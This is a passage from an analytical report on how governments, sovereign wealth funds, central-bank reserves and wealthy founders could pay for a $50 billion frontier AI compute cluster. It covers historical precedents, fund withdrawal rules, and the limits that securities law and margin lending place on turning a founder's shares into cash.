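Share of GDP is a fairer measure than dollars because the American economy has grown so much. At 0.4% of GDP, the United States could buy two clusters a year and have $20 billion left. One cluster a year would cost 0.16% of American GDP and 0.25% of China's, well below the peak of either program. The other seven countries would each have to spend at least 1% of GDP every year, a larger share than the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. The figure is about 1.0% for Germany, 1.3% for the United Kingdom and 2.7% for South Korea.

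The speed of approval varied. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved a full-scale program in June 1942, after the country had entered the war. President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing in May 1961 and had the first money within three months. But NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before anyone landed. Spending to stay at the frontier of AI has no end point like the landing, because a larger cluster overtakes each one within a year or so.

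The Manhattan Project also shows that a government can spend a very large sum without an informed vote. The Army hid the money in broad budget lines. House leaders learned of the project in early 1944, but most members of Congress found out what they had paid for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments still keep military spending secret. SIPRI estimates that 79% of Russia's national defense budget in 2025 was in a classified category with no further breakdown. A government could hide the purpose of a modern cluster from legislators, but it would struggle to hide the cluster itself, because Epoch AI can track the construction of large campuses in satellite images.

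### Would they really do it?

Recent defense spending suggests that large states can find the money when they want to. Military spending in Europe rose 14% in real terms in 2025, an increase of roughly $100 billion. Germany's rose 24%. The United States allocated $9.9 billion to one class of submarine that year and $13.9 billion to another, together about the yearly cost of a cluster built over two years. Between 2022 and 2025, Congress gave the Defense Department an extra $127 billion to support Ukraine, enough for two clusters.

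The pandemic is a more dramatic but less useful example, because the United Kingdom borrowed nearly all of the extra money it spent. According to the IMF, British public spending rose from 38.3% of GDP in 2019 to 49.3% in 2020, while the deficit rose from 2.4% to 12.9%. Interest rates were close to zero then and are much higher now.

Governments can also be slow to approve money and to spend it. Of the $127 billion for Ukraine, the Defense Department had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. Congress approved one Ukraine package of about $40 billion within a month in 2022, but took half a year over the one it passed in April 2024. Subsidies for chip factories took longer. Congress began work on them in 2020 and funded them in 2022, and the Commerce Department completed its first multibillion-dollar award, to TSMC, in November 2024. SpaceXAI went from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt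 at Colossus 2 in 16 months. By the time a government finished its tender, the cluster it had specified might no longer be near the frontier.

Public agencies have little experience buying computers on this scale. El Capitan, the US government's most powerful supercomputer when it opened, cost about $600 million, around 1% of the price of a cluster. Hiring is also difficult, because most US federal employees could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025, while AI companies were offering a few researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

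The Manhattan Project solved its staffing problem by using contractors. DuPont built the plutonium reactors, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. A government today could pay Microsoft or Oracle to build a cluster and Anthropic or OpenAI to train models on it. This would probably provide the staff and shorten construction, but the state would then depend on a few companies for expertise, even though it didn't need their money. Smaller countries would have less bargaining power because they have no leading developers of their own.

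These delays matter much less to a government that feels threatened enough. In peacetime, they explain why the United States has no public frontier cluster better than cost does. For South Korea or the United Kingdom, cost alone would be enough to explain the absence of one.

### Proposals for a publicly funded cluster

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs. He expected a leading run in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost $250 billion, or $50 billion a year for five years. If the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom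 and South Korea split the cost, they would spend about 0.1% of their combined GDP each year, equal to about 4% of their defense spending. If they split it in proportion to GDP, South Korea would pay about $2 billion a year, compared with $50 billion if it paid alone.

Belfield argued for a joint project partly because so few companies could afford such a training run, and he thought no start-up could raise the money. Anthropic has since raised up to $81 billion in a single stock-market listing, so private capital has been easier to get than he expected, and frontier development doesn't obviously need public money to continue. His other arguments don't depend on cost. He expects a joint project to be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single state. He says the case for one would be much weaker if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if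 developers could train models across many scattered sites.

Other proposals differ mostly in ambition:

- In 2023 a US government task force proposed a national computing service for researchers at $2.6 billion over six years, about a twentieth of the price of a cluster.
- In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people at most tasks. It gave no price.
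- In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN, with a budget of €30–35 billion for the first three years. That is 5–6% of the EU's annual budget each year.
- Later in 2025 Epoch AI asked how large an American project could get if it had the share of GDP that NASA had at its peak, about 0.8%. It would have $244 billion a year and could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 as large as the one Belfield expected in 2030.

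The European laboratory is the only one of these proposals for a specific new institution with an estimated cost near $50 billion. EU members could together afford it, but they would have to agree on a host country, a supplier and who may use the results, and they have struggled to agree on much smaller projects.

Belfield would start with a pilot and increase the investment only if it went well. Legislators would find a pilot easier to approve than $250 billion at once. But every increase would need another vote, in several parliaments, while a company such as Microsoft can decide on its next cluster in a board meeting.

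## Which states could pay from reserves or sovereign wealth funds?

Norway, Singapore and the richest Gulf states have saved enough to pay for a $50 billion cluster without raising taxes or borrowing. China, Japan and several other countries hold more than that in foreign currency, but they use it to support their own currencies and pay for imports. Most of these states could pay once, but very few could pay $50 billion every year without running down their savings. Norway comes closest, but it already spends that money on public services.

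### How a fund differs from reserves

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Many of the largest began with surplus oil income. According to the German research institute SWP, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had put their surplus oil income into such funds for years before Saudi Arabia decided to do the same. These funds have no depositors to repay and can wait decades for a return, so they often own buildings and private companies as well as shares and bonds. The government can withdraw money, though sometimes only under a law.

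Foreign-exchange reserves are foreign currency and securities that a central bank holds to support the country's currency and pay for imports. About 95% of the Saudi central bank's reserves are foreign securities, currency and bank deposits, and the rest is gold and claims on the IMF (Arab News, *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*). A central bank can sell most of these assets within days.

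Reserves are easier to sell than a wealth fund's assets but harder for a government to spend. A central bank usually buys its dollars with money it has created, and that money stays in circulation as banknotes and bank deposits. Japan's finance ministry holds most of the country's reserves and bought them by selling short-term yen debt, which it would still have to repay if it spent the dollars on chips.

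Governments sometimes move money from reserves to a fund. China set up China Investment Corporation in 2007 with $200 billion of its reserves. In March and April 2020, during an oil-price crash, Saudi Arabia moved $40 billion, or 80% of the price of a cluster, to its Public Investment Fund. According to S&P Global (2020), the finance minister linked these transfers to a fall in reserves.

### The largest funds

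| Fund | Size, $ billion | Liquid share | Who can take money out | 3% of the fund, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | 2,450 (September 2026) | 98% | Parliament, through the budget; about 3% a year on average | 74 |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | about 1,100 | Perhaps two thirds or more | The emirate's government, usually only when oil income is weak | 33 |
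| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | about 330 (2024) | Probably less than half | The emirate's government; no public rule | 10 |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | about 900 (2025) | Small | A board that the crown prince chairs; no public rule | 27 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | about 550 | Not published | The government; no public rule | 17 |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | about 1,000 | Probably most | The government, but the main savings fund only by law | 30 |
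| GIC (Singapore) | 800–900 | 69% (March 2024) | The government, up to half of expected returns; more with the president's consent | about 25 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | 324 (March 2025) | 51% | Same rule as GIC | 10 |
| China Investment Corporation | 1,330 (2023) | About half of its foreign portfolio | The central government; no public rule | 40 |

The figure for Norway's fund comes from NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), converted at about nine kroner to the dollar. ADIA, GIC and the Qatari and Kuwaiti funds do not publish their totals, so their figures are outside estimates. These estimates predate the Iran war that began in February 2026. China Investment Corporation also owns large stakes in China's state banks, which it could probably not sell to buy chips.

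The last column uses 3% because that is what Norway expects its fund to earn after inflation. An owner who takes out no more than that can, on average, do so forever. To pay $50 billion a year on those terms, a fund needs:

$50 billion / 0.03 = $1,667 billion

Only Norway's fund is that large, but a smaller fund could also spend its capital. If ADIA earned 3% a year after inflation and paid out $50 billion a year, it would last about 36 years. If the bill started at $50 billion and grew 2.3-fold each year, as the cost of the largest site recently has, ADIA would be nearly empty after four years.

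Kuwait shows how much a withdrawal rule can matter. After Iraq invaded in 1990, Kuwait took more than $80 billion from its savings, by common estimates, to pay for the war and rebuild. In 2020, the account that funds its ordinary budget almost ran out of money while the Future Generations Fund held hundreds of billions of dollars, which the government can't withdraw without a law. The emir suspended parliament in 2024, so passing such a law would now be much easier.

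Singapore has a single rule for spending investment returns from GIC, Temasek and its central bank. The budget received about S$27 billion ($21 billion) under this rule in fiscal 2025, but ministries had already planned to spend it. To pay for a cluster, the government would probably need the president's consent to draw on past savings, as it did during the pandemic.

### Norway has the money and a rule against spending it

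Norway's fund could raise $50 billion by selling 2% of its assets. At the end of June 2026, it held 72.1% of its assets in shares and 25.8% in bonds and similar securities, according to *The investments*, a report by the fund's manager, NBIM. The bonds alone were worth about $650 billion. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026), the fund then lost $31 billion on its investments in the third quarter, more than half the price of a cluster.

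Money from Norway's fund reaches the government only through the budget. According to the IMF, the government covers its budget deficit, not counting oil income, with transfers of around 3% of the fund's value at the end of the previous year. In *The Revised National Budget* (2026), the Norwegian government plans to spend 2.7% this year. The fund began the year with about 21,270 billion kroner, so 2.7% is roughly 574 billion kroner, or $64 billion. Spending the full 3% would free another $7 billion, a seventh of the cost of a cluster.

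The government tightened the limit in the 2018 budget by lowering the expected return from 4% to 3%, according to its *Fiscal policy in 2026*. At 4%, there would be about $31 billion to spare this year.

Parliament could still vote to pay for a cluster. The 3% limit applies on average over the business cycle, and Norway exceeded it during the pandemic. Paying for a $50 billion cluster over two years would raise withdrawals to about 3.8% of the fund each year. Norway could make up for this modest breach by spending less later, but repeating it every year would be harder. OECD economist Hansjörg Blöchliger describes a debate in Norway about tightening the rules, because withdrawals already pay for a rising share of public spending.

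One reason for the rule is to keep extra demand from pushing up prices and interest rates (World Ports, *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26*, 2026). A cluster would cost about 10% of a year's output in the non-oil economy, but around two thirds of the money would go on imported hardware, which adds little to demand at home. The rule is also meant to keep the oil wealth for later generations, and this is a stronger objection to buying chips that may last five years.

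Under its current mandate, Norway's sovereign wealth fund couldn't bypass the government budget and buy a cluster as an investment. It can own only listed shares, bonds, property and renewable-energy projects, all outside Norway, and can hold no more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. A data-center building might count as property, but the chips inside it would not. The fund owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large technology companies, so Norwegians already have a stake in many clusters, though they have no say over what anyone trains on them.

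### Saudi Arabia's fund has assets but little spare cash

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had 2.57 trillion riyals ($685 billion) invested at home and 663 billion riyals ($177 billion) abroad at the end of 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟* (2026). Much of the domestic money is in a 16% stake in Saudi Aramco and in unfinished developments such as Neom, a new city and industrial zone in the desert.

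That stake is hard to sell in bulk. Callen's *Financial Results Raise Questions About the PIF's Investment Strategy* estimates that 8% of Aramco was worth around $140 billion at the end of 2024, which makes PIF's whole stake worth about $280 billion on paper. But Saudi Arabia has sold Aramco shares to the public only twice, in 2019 and 2024, raising about $42 billion in total. PIF would have to raise more than that from Aramco shares to pay for one cluster. It also has few foreign shares it could sell quickly, at least in the United States, where its listed holdings are worth about $12 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi PIF holds US equity portfolio steady at $12bn*.

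Published figures for PIF's cash range from $15 billion to $93 billion:

- Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Public Investment Fund Strategy Shift 2026* gives around $15 billion for late 2024, the lowest since 2020.
- A PIF spokesman gave $60 billion in late 2025, in cash and similar instruments, according to Firstpost.
- Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Operating Profit Doubles, Assets Hit $1.21 Trillion* gives more than $93 billion for the end of 2025.

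The highest figure comes from accounts that combine PIF with the companies it controls. Those accounts include the full assets of banks, a telecoms business and a mining company (MEED, *PIF's 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift*, 2026), and PIF can't spend a bank's cash on chips. The $60 billion figure is probably the most useful, although it comes from a spokesman responding to a report that PIF had run short.

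The *New York Times* reported that representatives of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had been telling foreign investors that it could hardly commit any more money for the foreseeable future. But two months earlier, PIF had agreed to lead a $55 billion purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts, with about $20 billion of it borrowed. PIF can evidently still find very large sums for something it wants, with help from lenders.

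With $60 billion, PIF could pay for one cluster and have $10 billion left. It would then have to stop most of its building at home, where Callen says it invested $57 billion in 2024. PIF's largest dividend is from Aramco, whose base dividend of $21.9 billion a quarter gives PIF about $14 billion a year. At that rate, it would take three and a half years to cover the cost of a cluster.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has been replacing state money with borrowing. Cash injections from the government fell by more than 90% in 2025, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Doubles Profit to SAR65 Billion*. Borrowing by PIF and its companies rose 27%, to 725 billion riyals ($193 billion), MEED reports. PIF sold $7 billion of bonds in May 2026. It expects to return to international lenders in early 2027, according to Semafor's *PIF’s assets shrink by $10 billion*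 (2026).

The Saudi government can't easily step in. The IMF (2026) put its deficit at 5.8% of GDP in 2025 and projected 3.7%, or roughly $48 billion, for 2026, which is almost exactly the price of a cluster. The IMF made that projection in July, assuming that pipelines to the Red Sea would keep oil exports flowing. Callen has since warned that attacks on the main pipeline will shrink the economy by more than expected.

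PIF could still choose a cluster over other projects. It has already withdrawn from the LIV Golf tour, and AGSI's *The PIF’s 2026-30 Strategy Emerges Amid Heightened Regional Tensions, Uncertainty* expects Humain, the AI company PIF launched in 2025, to remain a priority. PIF could pay for one cluster if the crown prince wants it badly enough, but it would need lenders to cover most of the cost of building one every year.

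### What Gulf funds have paid for AI so far

Gulf funds appear in the announcements of many of the largest AI projects, but the announced totals are mostly other people's money.

| Project | Announced size | Cash from Gulf funds |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States (January 2025) | Up to $500 billion | About $7 billion from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI, according to The Information |
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, with BlackRock and Microsoft | Up to $100 billion, including debt | Part of a planned $30 billion from all investors, including MGX and Kuwait's fund |
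| Data centers with Brookfield, Qatar (December 2025) | $20 billion | Split between Brookfield and Qatar's fund not published |
| Humain's data centers, Saudi Arabia (January 2026) | Up to 250 megawatts | Up to $1.2 billion of financing, from a state infrastructure fund |
| Humain's investment in xAI (early 2026) | $3 billion | $3 billion |

Only about $10 billion of this is cash for which both the amount and the Gulf investor are known, and the $7 billion for Stargate comes from a press report of a commitment. Most of that money bought a share of somebody else's project, so these funds have acted as outside capital for American builders. Humain's stake in xAI, for example, became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged.

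The closest thing to a Gulf state's own frontier cluster is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Abu Dhabi could easily pay for it alone, since the $50 billion cost is less than 5% of the estimated assets of its sovereign wealth fund ADIA. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs ADIA, MGX and G42, so very few people would have to agree. The Gulf states need American licenses to import the best chips, which gives them a reason to bring in American partners even when they don't need the money.

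### Why buying chips with reserves can weaken a currency

Suppose a country imports $5 billion of goods a month and its central bank has $60 billion of reserves, enough for a year of imports. The central bank pays $50 billion to a chip supplier. It has not sold any of its own currency, so the payment alone does not move the exchange rate. But its remaining reserves cover only two months of imports. Importers and investors can see this, and some will exchange their money for dollars while they still can. The central bank must then spend its last $10 billion buying its own currency, raise interest rates sharply, or let the currency fall.

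If the government instead buys $50 billion on the currency market, it has to sell its own currency, which directly pushes its exchange rate down.

An outflow much smaller than the price of a cluster can weaken a country's currency. After the Iran war began, foreign investors cut their holdings of Egyptian government debt by about $17 billion, a third of the price of a cluster, and the pound fell by 14–17%, according to IMF economists cited by Asharq Al-Awsat. Egypt let the pound fall rather than spend its reserves supporting it, and much of the foreign investment later came back.

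A country with large reserves could pay for a cluster much more easily. The table gives approximate figures for late 2025, except Saudi Arabia's, which is for May 2026.

| Country | Reserves, $ billion | $50 billion as % of reserves | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,350 | 1.5 | Getting enough good chips |
| Japan | 1,340 | 4 | Yen debt that financed the reserves |
| Switzerland | 900, without gold | 6 | An independent central bank that limits payouts to the government |
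| India | 690 | 7 | Large energy imports and a weak rupee |
| Taiwan | 600 | 8 | Need for savings in case of a blockade or capital flight |
| Saudi Arabia | 488 | 10 | A fixed exchange rate with the dollar |
| Russia | about 440 within its reach | 11 | Sanctions and the war |

China could pay for a cluster from its reserves with hardly any effect on the yuan. Japan sold roughly $62 billion, more than the price of a cluster, in about a month in the spring of 2024 to support the yen, which had weakened again by July.

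Saudi Arabia's central bank is in a stronger financial position than PIF. The IMF judges reserves against a benchmark based on a country's exports, money supply and foreign debts, and generally considers 100–150% of it adequate. The IMF's *Saudi Arabia* (2025) put the kingdom's reserves at $415 billion at the end of 2024, or 187% of the benchmark, which was therefore about $222 billion. By May 2026 the central bank had $488 billion, enough for about 14 months of imports, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Forecasts Saudi Economy to Grow 5.5% in 2027*. If it spent $50 billion, it would still have almost twice the 2024 benchmark.

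Spending reserves on a cluster would leave Saudi Arabia with less money to defend the riyal in a later shock. The central bank has promised to exchange riyals for dollars at a fixed rate, and Saudi reserves fell by about $200 billion in little more than two years after oil prices collapsed in 2014. The country could probably afford one cluster, but buying one every year would be a serious risk.

### Russia's frozen reserves

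When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank had about $640 billion of reserves. Within days, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others banned transactions with it, which put roughly $300 billion out of its reach. The ruble lost about a third of its value against the dollar in two weeks. Russia doubled its interest rate to 20% and restricted how much money people could take abroad, and by May the ruble had more than recovered.

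Russia still owns the frozen assets but can no longer give orders to the custodians, the banks and brokers that hold securities on behalf of their owners. The largest share is at Euroclear, a custodian in Belgium. As the bonds Russia held there matured, the issuers paid Euroclear, which could not pass the money on. Euroclear now holds about €190 billion of Russia's assets, mostly in cash.

The dispute since then has been over who may use the money. Euroclear earned €6.9 billion on the cash in 2024, and the EU takes most of those profits for Ukraine. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to repay the loan from such profits. Other governments have therefore used assets that Russia can't spend to raise as much money as a cluster would cost. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, which ended the need for a unanimous vote to renew it every six months. That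 month, EU leaders failed to agree on lending Ukraine the cash itself because Belgium feared having to repay Russia. They borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court.

Freezing Russia's reserves took an invasion and unusual agreement among the world's main financial centers, so it is weak evidence that anyone would freeze a state's savings over an AI cluster. But it does show that a state can use its assets abroad only if the host governments allow it. Norway's fund, the most liquid in the world, must by its own rules invest entirely abroad, although most of its holdings are in friendly countries.

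Russia could still use its gold, which is in Moscow, and its Chinese yuan. Other central banks drew a similar lesson and bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024. A foreign custodian cannot freeze gold held in a domestic vault, but a chip supplier wants dollars, and a state under sanctions has to find somebody willing to exchange them for gold.

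## How much of a billionaire's fortune can be turned into cash?

A founder with $200 billion of shares in a very large listed company could probably pay for a $50 billion cluster by selling shares over about a year. Borrowing against the shares would raise less, and company rules can limit the amount to almost nothing. The closest precedent is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares that year and abandoned a planned $12.5 billion loan against his Tesla shares.

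### What a published net worth measures

Rich lists such as those of Forbes and Bloomberg mostly multiply the number of shares a person owns by the latest share price. That price comes from trades in a tiny fraction of the company's shares. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $2 trillion, so her stake is worth $200 billion on paper. If 0.4% of the company's shares, worth $8 billion, change hands on a typical day, her stake equals five weeks of total trading, so she could not sell it all at today's price.

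Some shares cannot be sold until certain conditions are met. SpaceX lists about 6.4 billion shares under Musk's name, but he can sell 1.3 billion of them only if the company reaches a series of market values and, depending on the award, either founds a city of a million people on Mars or runs enormous data centers in space. Until then he can only vote them. Another 350 million are options, which he must pay to convert into shares.

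Shares in private companies are also hard to sell, because they have no public market and the company can usually block a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. That was a very large sale for a private company, but it would cover only about an eighth of the price of a cluster.

### The rules on selling

After a stock-market listing, a contract called a lock-up usually bars insiders from selling their shares for a set time, typically 180 days. SpaceX signed one covering its own shares, which also bars pledging them as collateral or using derivatives to pass on the risk, unless Goldman Sachs agrees. A founder under similar terms could not borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

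Even after a lock-up ends, US securities law requires anyone who controls the company, such as a chief executive or large shareholder, to register their shares for sale or find an exemption. The usual exemption is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 144, which lets them sell, in any three months, up to the greater of 1% of the outstanding shares or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks (SEC, *Rule 144*, 2013). The sales must be routine trades through a broker, who may not seek out buyers. Shares acquired directly from a listed company must also be held for six months before they are sold.

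One percent of the founder's company is worth $20 billion. But 0.4% of the company trades each day, or 2% a week, so she could sell up to $40 billion a quarter under Rule 144. For a heavily traded company, the rule is probably less of an obstacle than finding buyers. Its limits may also change, since the SEC (2026) had a revision of the rule on its list of planned proposals in May.

A billionaire could sell shares faster through a registered offering, in which banks market a large block to many investors. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, raised about $20 billion this way from shares in T-Mobile US in June 2020, at a discount of a few percent. A registered offering needs the company's help. Musk and some other early SpaceX investors have a contract that lets holders of most of the shares it covers demand an offering, starting six months after the company's listing.

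A billionaire could also sell shares privately to a single buyer, who would receive restricted shares and would probably want a lower price in return. Restricted shares often carry a notice that they cannot be resold freely. Only the company's transfer agent, which keeps the register of shareholders, can remove the notice, and it needs the company's consent. The SEC does not intervene in disputes about removal. A founder who runs the company is unlikely to have trouble getting consent, but one whose board has fired her might.

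#### Trading plans and public reports

Insiders may not trade on important information that the public lacks, and many companies let them sell only in the weeks after quarterly results. A trading plan lets a founder sell despite these limits. While she has no inside information, she tells her broker how many shares to sell in the future and when. Since 2023 directors and executives have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before making the first sale under it, which delays a founder who wants $50 billion quickly.

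A billionaire insider could not sell her shares in secret. According to Achievable's *Rule 144*, a study guide for brokers, an insider files a notice of planned sales on Form 144 and reports each completed trade on Form 4 within two business days. Other investors would soon see how much she was selling and could guess how much more was coming.

### What remains after tax

If the founder sold 1% of the company each quarter at an unchanged price, she would receive $80 billion in a year. The top federal tax rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, made up of a 20% capital-gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. Founders typically paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly the whole price is a taxable gain:

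$80 billion × (1 − 0.238) = $61 billion

That would pay for a $50 billion cluster with $11 billion left over. To raise only the $50 billion, she would have to sell $65.6 billion of shares, about a third of her stake. State tax could use up the surplus from the larger sale. California taxes capital gains at up to 13.3%, which would leave her with about $50 billion from that sale, while Texas has no income tax.

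She could pay $50 billion a year for about three years, because she owns only 10% of the company and would have to sell 3.3% of it each year. A $100 billion campus would take about 20 months of share sales and leave her with 3.4% of the company.

#### Losing control of the company

Many founders hold shares with ten votes each, which become ordinary one-vote shares when sold. SpaceX's Class B shares work this way. A founder who owned 10% of a company, all in ten-vote shares, would have 53% of the votes if everyone else's shares had one vote each. Selling 1% of the company would reduce that to 49.7%, and selling 4% over a year would reduce it to 39%.

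A founder who sells shares might therefore risk losing her job long before she runs out of them. This is a good reason to borrow instead, or to sell any ordinary shares first.

### How far the price would fall

A large sale can lower the price in two ways. It adds supply, and it makes other investors wonder what the seller knows.

In 1972 the economist Myron Scholes published a study of several hundred sales of large blocks of US shares. Prices fell by about 2% on average, and the size of the block made little difference. The fall was larger when the seller was the company itself or one of its insiders, which suggests that buyers were reacting mainly to who was selling. A 2001 study by Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee covered two decades of ordinary insider trades and found that prices barely moved when insiders traded or reported their trades. Insider sales also did not predict poor returns,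 probably because people sell for many reasons unrelated to the company.

Hardly any of these sales were remotely as large as $20 billion, so they may not tell us much about paying for a cluster. Studies of big orders by investment funds do find that size matters. A common rule of thumb from that research is:

price fall ≈ daily volatility × √(amount sold / daily trading)

If the founder's shares typically move by 2% a day, selling $20 billion would lower the price by 2% × √(20/8) = 3.2%. Treating the whole year's $80 billion as one order gives 6.3%. These figures are rough because the rule comes from orders that are mostly smaller than a day's trading. It also doesn't allow for investors' alarm about the founder's intentions.

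The founder's sales over a year would still raise at least $50 billion after federal tax if the average price were up to 18% lower. But an 18% fall would also take $22 billion off the value of her remaining 6% of the company.

### Borrowing against shares

A margin loan is a loan secured on shares. The borrower keeps the shares, and usually the votes, and pays no capital-gains tax because a loan is not income. A founder who sold shares instead would have to sell $52.5 billion worth to have $40 billion after tax.

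A margin loan counts as outside capital, like any other loan. Banks protect themselves by lending much less than the pledged shares are worth. The loan divided by the shares' market value is the loan-to-value ratio. *Amendment No. 3 to Schedule 13D* (Musk 2022), a filing about Musk's bid for Twitter, gives unusually complete terms. The banks would lend him up to 20% of the value of his pledged Tesla shares. If the ratio rose above 35%, he would get a margin call, requiring him to bring it back to 25% within two business days.

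On those terms, the founder could pledge all $200 billion of her shares and borrow $40 billion, which is less than the price of a cluster. The margin call would come when the share price had fallen by:

1 − 0.20/0.35 = 43%

Her shares would then be worth $114 billion. To bring the loan back to 25% of their value, she would need $11.4 billion in cash. If she had already spent her cash on chips, she would have to sell $15.2 billion of the pledged shares, because each sale reduces the collateral as well as the loan. At the lower price, that is more than the value of the company's shares normally traded in three days, and she would have two days to raise the money. Her selling would probably lower the price further and could set off another margin call.

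Musk's lenders had other protections:

- He could not answer a margin call by pledging more shares, only with cash or by selling.
- If the share price fell by more than 60%, he would have to repay the whole loan.
- He could not use his other Tesla shares as security for new loans.
- He had to repay 5% of the loan each year and the rest after three years.

The interest rate was three percentage points above a standard market rate. If that market rate were 4%, a $40 billion loan would cost the founder $2.8 billion a year in interest and $2 billion in repayments. Musk's terms would have let him add the interest to the loan instead of paying it in cash, but the larger debt would have made a margin call more likely.

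It is also unclear whether banks would lend one person $40 billion. Musk needed 12 banks for a $12.5 billion margin loan. Morgan Stanley promised the most, $2 billion, although its largest margin loans were usually under $1 billion (Mathews 2022, *What to know about Elon Musk's $12.5 billion margin loan*). If each bank lent $2 billion, the founder would need 20 banks. Companies have arranged larger loans, however. By late 2025 SoftBank could borrow up to about $20 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm.

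#### Company limits on pledging

Many companies forbid their directors and executives to pledge shares, because a forced sale by an insider would hurt other shareholders. Tesla allows it, but in 2023 it capped its chief executive's borrowing at $3.5 billion or 25% of the value of the pledged shares, whichever is lower. Under that cap, the founder's $40 billion loan would shrink to $3.5 billion, or 7% of the price of a cluster.

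A founder who controls the board could try to change the company's rule on pledging shares, but lenders also want to be sure it won't change back. Musk's banks wanted Tesla to promise not to change its pledging policy until the loan was due. US companies must disclose how many shares their executives have pledged. Before its listing, SpaceX reported that Musk had pledged only 237,530 shares.

#### Does the 50% limit cover a loan for chips?

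The Federal Reserve limits some loans secured on shares, through Regulation U for banks and most other lenders and Regulation T for brokers. The best-known limit, unchanged since 1974, caps these loans at 50% of the value of listed shares.

The 50% limit covers only "purpose credit", a loan used to buy or hold listed shares and similar securities, so it does not apply to a loan for buying chips. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation U*, a guide for small lenders, confirms that a loan for any other purpose has no size limit, even if listed shares secure it. For a loan secured by listed shares and above $100,000, a bank must obtain a form on which the borrower states the purpose. Regulation T has a similar exception for brokers' loans, which count as purpose credit unless the customer states in writing beforehand that they are not (Code of Federal Regulations, 1999).

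The 50% limit would apply if the founder, instead of buying the chips herself, borrowed to buy new shares in a listed AI company that then built the cluster. The definition in the current text of eCFR's *Regulation U* includes loans whose "ultimate" purpose is to buy securities. The limit would make no difference to a loan like Musk's, because the banks capped it at 20%.

#### Prepaid forward sales

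In a prepaid forward sale, a bank pays a founder now for shares that she will deliver in a few years. She typically gets 75–90% of their current value. The number of shares she delivers depends on their price at that time, so she keeps some of the gain if the price rises, and the bank bears most of the loss if it falls. If the deal is structured correctly, she owes no capital-gains tax until delivery.

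A prepaid forward sale raises much more per share than a margin loan and usually involves no margin calls. But the bank protects itself by selling borrowed shares, which puts much the same pressure on the price as an ordinary sale, and the deal generally uses up the founder's Rule 144 allowance. The money is outside capital until she delivers the shares, because the bank has paid in advance and holds them as security.

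### Sales and loans compared

The table applies these limits to the founder's $200 billion stake. Each sale is spread over a year, and the tax figures cover only federal tax unless the row mentions California.

| Method | Cash before tax, $ billion | Cash after tax, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 1% of the company each quarter, price unchanged | 80 | 61 |
| The same, living in California | 80 | 50 |
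| The same sales at a 6% lower price | 75 | 57 |
| Pledge everything at 20% | 40 | 40 |
| Pledge under a $3.5 billion cap | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sell for a year, then pledge the rest at 20% | 104 | 85 |

A founder who both sold shares and borrowed would still not raise $100 billion in one year. The founder might nevertheless be able to pay for a $100 billion campus, because payments are made in stages and the founder could keep selling during construction.

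### Who holds the shares

Rich people depend on brokers and custodians to turn shares into cash. Most investors in US shares do not appear on the company's shareholder register. The Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper, tracks how many shares each bank and broker holds, and each bank or broker tracks which shares belong to which client. Some founders are on the company's register, but they still have to move their shares to a broker to sell them on an exchange.

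The founder would also need somewhere to keep the proceeds until she had to pay her suppliers. US deposit insurance generally covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank, so she would probably buy short-term Treasury bills and leave them with a custodian such as her broker. Brokers must keep clients' securities separate from their own, so she should get hers back if the broker failed, though perhaps not in time to pay for a delivery of chips.

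In an ordinary sale, the broker carries out the seller's orders, and many firms would compete for the fees. A margin loan gives the financial firm much more power. Under the terms of Musk's margin loan, companies in the Morgan Stanley group would have arranged the loan, held the pledged shares, calculated their value and controlled the account that held the shares and received their dividends. Musk would have kept his voting rights and could have sold pledged shares, but only if the money stayed in the account or went towards repaying the loan.

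### Musk's purchase of Twitter

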